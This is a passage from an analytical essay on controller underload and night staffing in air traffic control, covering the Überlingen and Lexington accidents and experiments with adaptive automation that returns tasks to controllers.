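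This differs from the vigilance decrement and from complacency about automation. A controller can be wide awake and watching every aircraft, and still decide not to follow a procedure. Giving that controller more aircraft might not help, especially if the habit began in heavy traffic. The alert contains no counts, though, so it doesn't show whether controllers skip procedures more often in light traffic than in heavy, or how many errors result.

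Managers can also let a precaution lapse, as happened with Zurich's night shift. The centre had once scheduled three controllers at night so that two could always work while the third took a break. When traffic was light, the third controller's break unofficially became longer. Staff shortages later led the centre to schedule only two controllers, but one of them still went to rest, which left the other working alone with nobody to catch his mistakes.

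The Zurich centre had written rules for controllers working a sector alone by day. According to the BFU's appendices, these required properly working radar, communications and visual conflict alert, as well as regular checks by a supervisor. The controller also had to ask for support in good time from the supervisor or a colleague at a neighbouring sector. The rules did not apply to the night shift, when one person could handle the whole airspace alone, with far less support. On the night of the collision, the centre met none of these conditions in full.

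A long run of quiet nights can make such an arrangement look safer than it is. The Eurocontrol alert warns that procedures often guard against rare combinations of events, so that "what can go wrong normally goes right". Suppose a centre has one controller work alone every night for five years (about 1,800 nights) without a collision. By the $3/n$ estimate from the previous section, the true risk could still plausibly be as high as one collision in 600 nights.

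The alert recommends explaining to controllers why each procedure exists and involving them in writing the rules. It also recommends that managers decide explicitly which procedures controllers may adapt, and within what limits. The last recommendation is the most relevant to Zurich, where managers knew about the unofficial practice but neither stopped it nor set conditions for it.

### What the investigators blamed

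The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after a TCAS command to climb. The BFU traced the second cause, which has little to do with the controller's workload, partly to unclear and contradictory rules on how pilots should respond to TCAS. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions.

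The BFU saw an organisational failure behind the late instruction. It listed as systemic causes that Skyguide, the company running the Zurich centre, had not kept all open workstations staffed at night and had tolerated single staffing for years. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide was the most widely criticised party and accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

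The case for blaming the equipment is stronger than the official list of causes suggests. The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, which the BFU thought was ample time for the controller to act. A working telephone would also have shortened his distraction and might have let Karlsruhe warn him. But the BFU considered the radar adequate for safe control even in backup mode, and noted that controllers must be able to keep aircraft apart without an alert. On this view, the equipment failures removed chances to recover from the mistake, but a properly staffed centre should not have needed those chances.

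The BFU wrote that on a typical night at Zurich, low workload was more likely than high workload to make a controller lose awareness of the traffic. However, it described the controller's workload as rising steadily in the minutes before the collision, leaving him less and less attention for the upper airspace. It also found that he had understood the traffic well earlier in the night. There is little sign that boredom had dulled his attention. Light traffic contributed mainly by making it seem safe for his colleague to rest.

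Local overload therefore fits the events better than underload. The BFU said that one controller could generally have handled the three aircraft safely, but also that this controller could not carry out all the tasks he had taken on. Both statements can be true if the difficulty came from the second workstation, the telephone and the extra duties. The BFU also criticised how he had set his priorities. Bahrain objected that the conclusions could make individuals look at fault when the organisation had not given them adequate training or support.

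The BFU recommended that at least two controllers be on active duty in Zurich at all times, with another for the regional approaches and more to cover breaks. This would reduce each person's workload on a quiet night, so it would make little sense if too little work had been the main problem. Eurocontrol's *Study Report on Selected Safety Issues for Staffing ATC Operations* (2006), which grew out of the response to Überlingen and a runway collision at Milan's Linate airport, lists the lack of a backup when one person works alone as a hazard, but also warns that overstaffing may lead to boredom and distraction. At Zurich, a second controller would probably have made the night safer even if somewhat bored, because they would have needed to notice the conflict only once in three and a half minutes.

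## The 2006 Lexington crash and the single controller in the tower

Before dawn on 27 August 2006, an airliner tried to take off from the wrong runway at Blue Grass Airport in Lexington, Kentucky. It crashed just beyond the end of the runway, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. As at Zurich four years earlier, one controller was working alone at night in a facility meant to have two. The Zurich controller was overloaded in the minutes before the collision, but the Lexington controller had so little traffic that he had started his paperwork.

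### How the crew took the wrong runway

Comair flight 5191 was a regional jet bound for Atlanta. The controller had told the crew to use runway 22, which was lit and 7,003 feet long. They used runway 26, which was unlit, 3,501 feet long and open only in daylight. According to the FAA's *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, an account of the accident for safety training, the aircraft needed 3,744 feet just to reach the speed at which the pilot could lift its nose.

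The two runways began close together. To reach runway 22, the crew had to taxi across the end of runway 26 and continue a short way. Instead, they stopped at the line before runway 26, believing they had reached runway 22, and then turned onto runway 26.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the available cues to identify their location, and to check that they were on the correct runway before taking off. The crew had set a heading pointer to 227 degrees, the heading of runway 22, but the aircraft was pointing at 266 degrees when they began take-off. They had also chatted for about 40 seconds while taxiing, which the Board named as a contributing factor. Two other crews had followed the same route minutes earlier and found runway 22 without difficulty.

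### What the controller did and could have seen

The controller was responsible for every tower and radar position. Plane & Pilot's *What If* lists the jobs as giving route clearances, directing aircraft on the ground, controlling the runway and working a radar position. In the last few minutes, he handled three departures:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:02:01 | The Comair crew say they are ready to taxi, and the controller sends them to runway 22 |
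| 06:02:17 | Comair starts to taxi, and at about the same time a SkyWest flight takes off |
| 06:03:38 | An American Eagle flight takes off |
| 06:04:33 | Comair stops at the line before runway 26 |
| 06:05:15 | The Comair crew say they are ready to go |
| 06:05:18 | The controller clears them for take-off, without naming the runway |
| 06:05:24 | Comair starts to move across the line |
| 06:05:40 | The controller hands the American Eagle flight to the Indianapolis centre |
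| 06:05:41 | Comair starts to turn onto runway 26 |
| 06:06:05 | Comair's engines speed up for take-off |
| 06:06:33 | Comair hits an earth bank beyond the end of the runway |
| 06:07:17 | The controller, who has heard a noise and seen a fire, calls the emergency services |

After the handoff at 06:05:40, the controller turned to a console in the middle of the room and started counting the paper strips for the flights he had handled that night. He did not see the take-off. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (10 April 2007), a letter to the head of the FAA, notes that he had an unobstructed view of the places where aircraft wait for each runway.

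The Comair aircraft stopped at the wrong line for about 50 seconds, and the controller cleared it for take-off 45 seconds after it stopped. A crew might have paused there before crossing runway 26, so the stop did not prove a mistake. The turn onto that runway was much clearer evidence. Once the turn began, the controller had 24 seconds to stop the crew before their engines sped up, and a little longer while the aircraft was still slow enough to brake. The aircraft hit the bank 52 seconds after it began to turn.

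The turn began one second after the controller finished with the American Eagle flight, so he was counting strips and had no urgent radar work when the mistake was easiest to see. Hall (2007), the head of the NTSB's air traffic control group, concluded in *Air Traffic Control*, a slide presentation at the Board's public meeting, that no radar duties had interfered with the controller's tower duties for this flight.

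The controller missed a chance to notice that the Comair aircraft was in the wrong place before he cleared it for take-off. According to Hall, he scanned runway 22 and checked the radar before giving the clearance, while the aircraft was standing at the wrong line. A controller can see that runway 22 is empty without checking where the departing aircraft is. The Board found that he did not expect any problem with the taxi and was paying more attention to his radar duties than to his tower duties.

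It was also dark, an hour before sunrise with no moon, so the controller might not have recognised the wrong turn at a glance. He later acknowledged that he might have detected the mistake if he had been looking out of the window.

### Why he was not watching

A second letter to the FAA, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) of 28 August, explains how the controller normally decided whether to watch a take-off. FAA rules did not require controllers to watch every take-off. They told controllers to give priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts, and to use their judgement about everything else. This controller watched when another aircraft was approaching to land, because he had to be sure that the departing one would be gone in time. When none was approaching, he might watch or do something else.

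This is closer to underload than anything the investigators found at Überlingen. One more aircraft, on approach to runway 22, would have given the controller a reason to watch Comair. The case fits Jerison and Pickett's idea that people look carefully only as long as looking seems worthwhile. The sky was empty and the crew had repeated their instructions correctly, so he had little reason to expect watching to achieve anything.

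There is less sign that boredom had dulled the controller's attention. He chose to count traffic, a task that could have waited. The tower's procedure required a count every hour, but he usually let the flight strips pile up and counted them once near the end of the shift.

Tiredness is a competing explanation. The controller had worked from 6:30 am to 2:30 pm the day before, napped badly in the afternoon and returned for the night shift at 11:30 pm. The nap, about two hours long, was his only sleep in the previous 24 hours. That was typical of controllers, who reported sleeping an average of about two hours before midnight shifts, according to EHS Today's *Controller Fatigue Threatens Air Safety* (2007).

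The Board concluded that the controller was most likely fatigued but could not determine how much this affected his decision to count strips, partly because he didn't consistently watch take-offs anyway. Fatigue would be a much more likely explanation if he had always watched them and failed to do so only that night.

### Missing a pilot's mistake is different from causing a loss of separation

No two aircraft came close to each other at Lexington, and the controller's instructions would have been safe if the crew had followed them. An accident like this would therefore not appear in the files of operational errors, and Murphy's curve of errors against traffic does not measure how often such accidents happen.

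The difference matters because losses of separation should fall with the number of pairs of aircraft, while pilots' mistakes should fall only in proportion to the number of aircraft. Suppose that pilots make $e$ dangerous mistakes per aircraft-hour and that the controller misses a fraction $m$ of them. With $n$ aircraft, the number of missed mistakes per hour is

$$r = e\,n\,m,$$

and the ratio between light and moderate traffic is

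$$\frac{r_L}{r_M} = \frac{n_L}{n_M} \times \frac{m_L}{m_M}.$$

The weak version of the underload claim is true whenever controllers miss a larger share of mistakes in light traffic. The strong version, that light hours are riskier, requires a much larger increase in that share. If light traffic means a third as many aircraft, the share would have to more than triple.

The Lexington controller watched take-offs more reliably when another aircraft was arriving, which suggests that his own $m$ was higher when traffic was light. One person's account can't show how common this is, but it does show that the error records could be right about separation and still omit a reason quiet periods are less safe than they look.

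The April letter describes another case in which a controller missed a mistake in light traffic. In December 2002, a controller in Guam was responsible for two aircraft approaching different airports. One of them, a Philippine Airlines Airbus, descended too low, and the controller did not pass on a low-altitude warning that lasted 82 seconds. The aircraft hit power lines and missed houses and the ground by about 30 feet. The controller first said she had been away from her position doing the traffic count, but recordings showed she was there. She also said these warnings were so frequent that she paid them less attention.

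Confusing airport layouts may be a more important cause of wrong-runway take-offs than light traffic. After the crash, the FAA reviewed wrong-runway events at US airports from 1981 to 2006. Its account gives two totals, 80 and 117. The most events occurred at Cleveland, Houston Hobby, Salt Lake City and Miami, where features such as closely spaced runway ends make it easier to take the wrong runway. Lexington had three of the same features. However, the review compared counts of events, without adjusting for the number of take-offs at each airport.

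### The rule that two controllers should work at night

The staffing rule came from the kind of error that appears in the files. On 17 August 2005, a controller at Raleigh-Durham in North Carolina was working the tower and radar alone when he cleared an arriving aircraft to descend into the path of one that had just taken off. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of Staffing at FAA's Combined Radar Approach Control and Tower* (2007), the FAA's vice president for terminal services was surprised to learn that only one controller had been working, and told his three area directors that facilities with both a tower and a radar room should have one controller for each job on the midnight shift.

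He gave this guidance only by word of mouth. The area directors were to tell their local managers, who were to tell the manager of each facility. Until after the crash, nobody checked whether facilities were following the guidance.

Lexington's manager knew about the guidance but had too few staff to follow it consistently. Nine months before the crash, he wrote to his staff that the facility could rarely spare a second controller for the midnight shift, according to Government Executive's *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing* (2007). The facility hired four controllers in the six months after the accident and two more later.

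The auditors looked at 62 facilities roughly similar in complexity to Lexington. Three of them, Lexington, Duluth and Fargo, had a single controller on the night of the crash. The auditors also examined 2,100 midnight shifts from the previous year at 15 of the facilities, to see how common this was. They found one controller on 234 of these shifts, or 11.1 percent.

That average depends heavily on Duluth, which accounted for 133 of the 234 shifts. Without Duluth, the figure is about 5 percent. The auditors' range for all 62 facilities was 1 to 22 percent.

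If staffing had no effect on safety, about 11 percent of night-time accidents at these facilities would still happen while a controller was working alone, so one accident in a single-staffed tower is weak evidence that single staffing is dangerous.

The auditors also examined position logs, which record who is working each job, at six facilities. At several of these, two controllers on the roster at night routinely combined all the positions and took turns, one working while the other had a break. Controllers on the night shift at Zurich had developed the same habit. Comparing shifts with one and two controllers on duty would therefore understate any benefit of having two people working at once.

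### What the Board decided about staffing

The Board found that scheduling one controller was contrary to the FAA's verbal guidance, but that "it cannot be determined if this decision contributed to the circumstances of this accident". It did not include staffing or the controller's fatigue in the probable cause or the contributing factors.

The Board was more definite about monitoring, finding that the controller missed the take-off because he was doing a lower-priority task that could have waited until he had handed Comair to the next facility. It also found the FAA's procedures deficient because they did not encourage controllers to watch aircraft on the ground as well as they could. The contributing factor it assigned to the FAA was that its rules allowed an aircraft to cross one runway on its way to another without a separate clearance.

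The Board's members voted 3–2 that the controller was not to blame, according to Insurance Journal (2007). Two of the five, Deborah Hersman and Kathryn Higgins, attached concurring statements to the report. Hersman agreed that the crew's failure was the primary cause but thought the Board should have added nine contributing factors, including the controller's fatigue and the tower's short staffing, Claims Journal (2007) reported.

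Hersman's case is strongest on fatigue, because the controller's sleep is well documented and the Board accepted that he was probably tired. But to show that fatigue contributed to the crash, she would need a reason to think a rested controller would have watched this take-off, and his usual practice makes that uncertain.

### Whether a second controller would have seen the mistake

Hilton Hall told the Board that a second controller "would not have given another set of eyes outside of the control tower", because he thought that person would have been downstairs at the radar screen. The controllers' union disagreed. Its president told a newspaper he believed a second person would have prevented the accident, and the union petitioned the Board over its findings (Claims Journal, 2008).

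Hall's argument depends on where the second controller would have worked. The verbal guidance let a manager close the radar room at night and move the radar work up to the tower, as long as the second controller moved too. Lexington's tower had a radar display, which the controller was using that night. Under this arrangement, both controllers would have had a view of the runways, although one would have been looking mainly at a screen.

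A second controller downstairs could also have helped indirectly, by relieving the tower controller of radar work while the Comair plane stood at the wrong line. The Board found that attention to radar was part of the reason he did not notice the plane there. This help would have mattered less once the plane began to turn. By then he was no longer handling the American Eagle flight, and a controller with only tower duties could still have decided to count flight strips.

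Nor does a controller with only tower duties look outside all the time. The August letter cites research which found that tower controllers spent about 38 percent of their time looking out of the windows. A rough model gives some idea of what this means for the 24 seconds between the start of the turn and the start of the take-off. If each spell of looking elsewhere lasts $a$ seconds on average, and its length varies at random, the chance that a controller doesn't look out at all in $w$ seconds is

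$$0.62\,e^{-w/a}.$$

With spells of 15 seconds, the controller would look out at least once in those 24 seconds about 87 percent of the time, and with spells of a minute, about 58 percent. Both lengths are invented. The chance of noticing the mistake would be lower, because a controller who looks out may look in the wrong place.

The April letter describes two incidents from the summer of 2006 in which a second controller was in a position to catch the first one's error, but only one did. At Chicago O'Hare, a controller cleared a Boeing 737 to take off across the path of a Boeing 747 that was still rolling after landing. Another controller nearby was supposed to listen to his radio calls and help, but had not plugged in his headset. The 737's crew saw the danger and passed less than 100 feet above the 747. At San Francisco a month earlier, a controller cleared three aircraft to take off on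 intersecting runways. Another controller in the tower noticed and warned the first, who stopped one of the aircraft before it reached the other runways.

Neither tower was quiet in the way Lexington's was, and in both cases the controller made the original mistake. The two cases suggest that a colleague's value depends on whether that colleague is following the traffic. At Lexington, a second controller working in the tower would probably have improved the chances of someone seeing the turn. A controller at a screen downstairs would have improved them only slightly, and one on a break would not have improved them at all. The Board was right that it could not determine whether the staffing decision contributed to the crash, but the decision may still have affected the risk.

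### Changes to the rules

Most of the Board's recommendations to the FAA about controllers would have given the Lexington controller a reason to look outside without adding traffic. The Board asked the FAA to bar controllers from clearing an aircraft for take-off until it had crossed every runway on its taxi route, and to discourage administrative tasks such as the traffic count while aircraft were moving in the controller's area. It also repeated two recommendations from 2000 that controllers should give a separate clearance for each runway crossing.

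Under these rules, the controller would have had to watch the Comair jet cross runway 26 before clearing it to take off, and he would have seen that it had not crossed. Lexington's manager adopted such a rule locally in January 2007. The FAA later amended its regulations to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing. Each extra step adds slightly to the controller's taskload at the point where a pilot's mistake would be visible. This is a more precise remedy for light traffic than giving the controller more aircraft, which would also divide his attention.

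The Board also asked the FAA to give controllers longer rest periods between shifts and less disruptive shift rotations, and to train them in judgement and vigilance. The FAA responded by forming a working group on schedules. The union complained that its members had lower status in the group than FAA managers.

The FAA put the staffing guidance in writing on 17 November 2006. Facilities with both tower and radar services were to keep the two jobs separate as far as possible, except in emergencies or unforeseen circumstances. Between 10:30 pm and 6:30 am, one controller could still do both jobs during a colleague's short meal or toilet break if traffic was very light. The Comair flight crashed at 6:06 am, so the rule could still have allowed one controller to work alone at that moment if three departures in about four minutes counted as very light traffic. A facility could also close its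 radar operation at night and pass the airspace to a larger facility.

The written rule still allowed airports with only a tower to have a single controller at night. In March 2011, the only tower controller on duty at Washington's Reagan National Airport fell asleep, and two airliners landed without clearance from the tower. More cases of controllers asleep on duty came to light that spring, and the FAA put a second controller on the midnight shift at more than two dozen facilities.

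The argument for a second person is simpler in these cases than at Lexington. A colleague only has to notice that nobody is answering the radio, rather than spot a wrong turn in the dark within 24 seconds. But if the two controllers take turns resting, as the auditors found in 2006, the one working may be as alone and as tired as a controller with no colleague.

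## Automation that returns tasks to controllers when traffic is light

Adaptive automation is meant to keep the controller at a quiet position attentive, whereas a second controller provides another person to watch the traffic. The computer takes over tasks when the controller is busy and returns some when there is too little to do. Only returning tasks is a remedy for underload, but most experiments in air traffic control have tested the computer taking them over.

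Facilities already do something similar without computers when they merge positions at night, so that each controller's traffic falls less than the facility's total traffic. An adaptive system can act faster and return one task instead of a whole sector.

### How the control loop works

An adaptive system repeatedly measures the traffic or the controller's state. If the result is past a threshold, the system moves a task between the controller and the automation and announces the change.

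Suppose a computer sends routine altitude clearances to aircraft in an arrival sector. When traffic falls to five aircraft, the computer returns this task to the controller and displays a message to that effect. The controller then has a reason to look at each aircraft's altitude and the traffic around it. When traffic builds to ten aircraft, the computer takes the task back.

A controller who misses the announcement may wait for the computer to clear an aircraft that is now the controller's responsibility. Without an announcement, the controller may not notice the change, just as the Zurich controller did not know that he had lost his conflict alert.

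*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal of adaptive automation as keeping a person's workload within a band. It treats too little work as seriously as too much, and argues that automation should do less when things become quieter.

### Choosing the trigger

Designers can base the switch on several kinds of measurement, or on none:

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness in light traffic |
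|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | Computers already count them | Is the same for an alert controller and a sleepy one |
| Performance | Is closest to what matters | There are few actions to measure |
| Eye movements or brain activity | Gives a continuous reading | Is noisy and only indirectly related to missed conflicts |
| Fixed schedule | Is simple and predictable | May return work at a bad moment |
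| Controller's own choice | Causes no surprises | Requires controllers to notice their own lapses |

Performance is hardest to measure when the computer is doing most of the work. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, could not measure their participants' performance because full automation left the participants with no actions to score. Even when there are actions to score, a drop in performance shows up only after the person's attention has slipped.

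Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The slow theta and alpha rhythms tend to strengthen as vigilance falls, while the faster beta rhythms tend to strengthen as it rises. In 1995, Alan Pope and colleagues described a system that used a ratio of these rhythms to switch a task between manual and automatic. It recalculated the ratio every two seconds from the last 40 seconds of signal.

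Controllers who choose when to switch may realise too late that they need to, just as they may ask for help too late in a traffic surge. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a compromise in which the system switches by default and the operator can override it. This improved performance in a simulated robotic-arm task. The override lets operators reject changes they don't want, but it helps less when they haven't noticed a lapse.

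### Why one threshold is not enough

A system with a single threshold can switch back and forth even if its measurements are perfect, because moving a task changes the workload that triggered the move. Suppose a controller's workload is 30 on some scale when a task is automated and 50 when it is manual, and the threshold is 40. The system measures 30 and returns the task to the controller. At the next check it measures 50 and automates the task again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

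The solution is to have a lower threshold $L$, below which the system returns the task, and an upper threshold $U$, above which it takes the task back. If the task adds $\Delta$ to the workload, a controller who was just below $L$ will end up just below $L + \Delta$. The system will leave the task there as long as

$$U - L \geq \Delta.$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is 20, so thresholds of 35 and 55 would work. The controller would receive the task at 30 and keep it at 50.

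Switching based on a traffic count avoids this loop, because returning a task does not change the number of aircraft. But if the only threshold is six aircraft, the automation will still switch repeatedly when a sector alternates between five and six.

Noise is another reason to separate the thresholds. Suppose that a controller's true workload stays midway between them and that the system takes an independent reading every 30 seconds. If the readings vary normally around the true value, the expected number of switches is as follows:

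| Distance from the true value to each threshold | Chance that a reading causes a switch | Switches per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single threshold) | 50% | 60 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 19 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 3 |

Real readings taken close together tend to be similar, so the actual numbers would be lower, but a wider gap would still reduce switching.

The drawback of a wider gap is a slower response. If the controller's workload fell by one standard deviation, a system with a single threshold would return the task after about 36 seconds on average, while one with the widest gap in the table would take about three minutes.

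Designers can also set a minimum time between changes. Di Flumeri and colleagues used one threshold but checked it only every five minutes, which allowed at most eight changes in a 45-minute session. This prevented rapid switching, but if a controller's attention slipped just after a check, the system could have taken nearly five minutes to respond.

### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known experiment on returning automated work to people used a flight simulation rather than air traffic control. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants spend three 30-minute sessions watching for failures in an automated engine-status task while also doing a tracking task and managing fuel.

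One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, only participants who had monitored poorly up to that point did so. In the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

All groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though the computer was running the engine task again.

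Some improvement in the second group might have happened anyway, because people chosen for an unusually poor result often do better next time. That can't explain the first group's result, because everyone in that group took over the task. The first group also shows that a fixed schedule can work without measuring the person's state.

It is less clear why the manual spell helped. The spell may have reminded people what a failure looked like, made them trust the automation less, or interrupted a monotonous job. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the manual spell with a short break and with a few deliberate failures. If either worked as well, the automation would not need to hand back control.

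The experiment is also a weak test of performance under light workload, because participants had two other tasks throughout. They may have neglected the engine display because they were busy elsewhere and expected the automation to work. The result is good evidence that a period of manual control can reduce complacency, but only indirect evidence that it would help someone with almost nothing to do.

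Later researchers asked how short and how frequent the periods of manual control could be. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* set out to test five-minute manual periods separated by about 20 minutes of automation. That pattern would switch the task between person and automation nearly five times an hour, compared with twice in the 90 minutes of the original experiment.

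### What the air traffic control experiments tested

In 1997, Brian Hilburn and colleagues published an experiment in which controllers used a descent advisor, a tool that helps them plan when and how arriving aircraft should descend. They compared fixed manual control and fixed automation with an adaptive schedule that provided the tool's help when traffic was heavy. Physiological measurements suggested that shifting tasks in this way could help manage mental workload.

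Hilburn's adaptive schedule left controllers with more of the work in light traffic. But the results concerned workload, and a higher workload in light traffic does not show that controllers would have missed fewer conflicts. In heavy traffic, the controllers' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were about the same size with fixed automation as with fixed manual control. Pupil size may have already reached its limit, in which case it could not have shown any reduction in effort from the automation.

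David Kaber and colleagues studied in 2005 which parts of a controller's job were best suited to adaptive automation. In their simulation, the computer could help with gathering information, analysing it, making decisions or carrying out actions, and a measure of workload determined when it did so. People adapted better when it helped with gathering information or carrying out actions than when it helped with analysis or decisions. The difference was clearest when people were working manually.

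That pattern makes sense if people need to understand the reasoning behind a plan before they can take it over. A controller can resume sending clearances at once, but must work out what the computer intended before resuming the planning. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing* describes two experiments with the same four functions, conducted partly to find out how a system could use the controller's awareness of traffic as a trigger.

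Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested 12 student controllers finishing three years of training. Each worked two 15-minute simulations that began with easy traffic and ended with hard traffic. In one, the display changed whenever the student's EEG workload score, averaged over 30 seconds, rose above a threshold. It then highlighted the calling aircraft, made collision alerts more noticeable, and hid less important alarms and aircraft irrelevant to the sector.

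Students responded faster with the changing display, and their EEG scores in the hard period were lower. Their own workload ratings for the whole run did not differ significantly. When the EEG score was below the threshold, the display went back to normal, but the students received no extra work. Aricò and colleagues describe this as preventing underload, but the system only avoided making an easy period even easier.

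Di Flumeri and colleagues came closest to testing a remedy for underload. Fourteen professional Italian controllers each worked two 45-minute simulations based on traffic at Munich. In one, the computer did nearly all the work throughout. In the other, it returned some of the work if the controller's EEG had mostly indicated low vigilance over the previous five minutes. The controller then had to accept each aircraft manually and deal with any predicted conflicts, with prompts from the computer. The sector also became larger, and questions about the traffic appeared on the screen.

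When the system could return work to them, controllers spent 39 percent of the time in a state of low vigilance, as measured by EEG, compared with 60 percent under constant automation. Their average vigilance score fell by 21.4 percent between the first and last five minutes, compared with 49.9 percent under constant automation, although the researchers did not test this difference statistically. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner when the system could return work.

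These results are encouraging, but there are several reasons to be cautious about them:

- The EEG score was both the trigger and the main measure of success. The system had learned to recognise high vigilance from the start of a practice run, when controllers answered two questions, and low vigilance from the end, when they only watched. The manual mode also included questions, so the score may have risen partly because controllers were answering them.
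- In manual mode, the display highlighted any aircraft that the controller had not looked at in the time it took to fly 1.5 nautical miles. This could have sped up some first looks. At 250 knots it would take about 22 seconds, though, and the average first look came within about five seconds, so the highlighting can't explain most of them.
- There was no comparison in which the system returned work at random times. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not show that timing the change by EEG was better than timing it some other way.

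The abstract also states that performance measures confirmed the results, but the paper later says that performance could not be measured. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, a review, reports better performance in air traffic control studies that used this kind of automation. This is true of the response times in Aricò's experiment, but the automation there relieved controllers in heavy traffic.

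The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | What changed | Returned work? | Light traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Participants took over a monitored task for 10 minutes | Yes | No, participants had two other tasks |
| Hilburn and colleagues | A descent advisor helped according to traffic | Partly | Yes, but the results concerned workload |
| Kaber and colleagues | A computer helped according to workload | Mainly relief | Not tested separately |
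| Aricò and colleagues | Display aids came on at high workload | No | Only as a comparison |
| Di Flumeri and colleagues | Tasks became manual at low vigilance | Yes | No, about 100 aircraft in 45 minutes |

Di Flumeri's controllers, like the students in Oklahoma, had a lot to monitor but few tasks to perform. None of these experiments showed that returning tasks to controllers helps them catch more conflicts when they are handling only a few aircraft.

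More recent work has not closed this gap. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support for Air Traffic* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) used the quality of controllers' decisions to trigger support, but the system was designed to prevent high workload. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined results from 2000 to 2025 across several kinds of industrial work and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. The reduction in workload is not evidence that adaptive automation would help underloaded controllers, who need more to do.

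### Objections to returning tasks

Returned tasks may be busywork. In 2006, counting flight strips took the Lexington controller's eyes off the runway. A returned task is useful only if it directs the controller's attention to the traffic. Accepting a handoff does this because the controller has to look at the aircraft and its surroundings. Some of the questions in Di Flumeri's experiment may have done so too, but a controller answering a question about one aircraft is not looking at the others.

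Each time the computer returns a task, the controller also has to notice the change, remember how to do the task and find out what the computer has already done. As with a sudden rise in traffic, this could take attention from the radar display just when the controller needs to watch it. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied how practice affects the benefits and drawbacks of such shifts. Frequent practice might make the shifts easier, but frequent shifts would also give the controller more chances to lose track of which tasks the computer is doing.

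Physiological triggers will often be wrong if real lapses are uncommon. In Aricò's experiment, the EEG classifier was right about 75 percent of the time on the calibration data. Suppose that a vigilance classifier had the same accuracy for alert and inattentive controllers, and that controllers were inattentive 10 percent of the time. The share of its warnings that were right would be

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.10}{0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.90} = 25\%.$$

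Aricò's figure comes from individual readings, and averaging them over 30 seconds should improve it. But even at 90 percent accuracy, half the warnings would be false. This may be tolerable, because giving an attentive controller a routine task does little harm beyond the extra transition. False warnings would be more serious if the system called in another controller each time.

A correct drowsiness warning can still lead to the wrong response. A controller's EEG may show drowsiness at 4 am because of boredom, lack of sleep or both. More work might help with boredom, but a controller who has slept two hours in the past day needs rest, and giving them a safety-critical task could make matters worse.

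The most serious objection is that people may do the returned task less accurately than the computer. Let $f$ be the fraction of conflicts that the automation misses, and $c_0$ the fraction of those that a controller catches when the task is always automated. Suppose that returning the task for a share $s$ of the time raises this to $c_1$ while the automation is running, but that the controller misses a fraction $h$ of conflicts during the manual spells. Returning the task reduces the total number of missed conflicts only if

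$$(1-s)\,f\,(1-c_1) + s\,h < f\,(1-c_0).$$

In a hypothetical example, a controller works manually for 10 minutes in every 90 and misses 10 percent of conflicts during that time. These manual periods raise the share of the automation's misses that the controller catches from 30 to 60 percent. Returning the task reduces missed conflicts overall if the automation misses more than about 3.2 percent of conflicts, and increases them if it misses fewer.

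The balance changes if the computer keeps checking the controller's work in the background. If it catches 95 percent of the conflicts the controller misses, returning the task helps as long as the automation misses more than about 0.16 percent of conflicts. Designers could also return only tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. Both options make the returned work safer, but a controller who knows that the computer will correct every mistake may not become much more attentive.

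### Simpler ways to keep controllers attentive

The most obvious alternative is to shorten monitoring sessions. Thackray and Touchstone suggested a limit of about 90 minutes for a task like theirs, but Bailey's data from working centres showed no clear rise in errors over a session. Shortening every session would therefore probably have little effect, and would require more handovers. Shorter sessions make more sense at night, since the NORAD operators' performance declined over time only on the night shift.

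A supervisor can also plant test events, artificial problems that the controller is supposed to notice. People tend to overlook rare targets, and test events should counteract this by making problems less rare. They would also measure the controller's performance when there are few real problems. In an experiment with 80 students, people looked longer at an automated task when the automation never worked than when it always did, which suggests that visible failures make people watch more closely.

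The earlier signal-detection example shows what planted events might achieve and what they would cost. Suppose that they raise the share of aircraft pairs that the observer expects to conflict from 1 percent to 10 percent:

| Per 10,000 real pairs, including 100 conflicts | Without planted events | With planted events |
|---|---|---|
| Planted conflicts | 0 | 1,000 |
| Real conflicts missed | 51 | 22 |
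| Safe pairs mistaken for conflicts | 12 | 127 |

The observer catches 29 more real conflicts, but this requires ten planted conflicts for each real one and leads to about 115 more unnecessary actions. Controllers know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so they would probably start with a lower miss rate and gain less from the planted conflicts.

Planted aircraft also pose a danger in live air traffic control that they did not for the NORAD operators, who only had to identify them. A controller might turn a real aircraft to avoid a false one, or mistake a real conflict for a test. The tests would be safer if they used information that never led to a clearance, such as a clearly invalid altitude that disappeared once the controller reported it. However, the Oklahoma experiments showed that a person can be good at spotting invalid altitudes and still miss a conflict.

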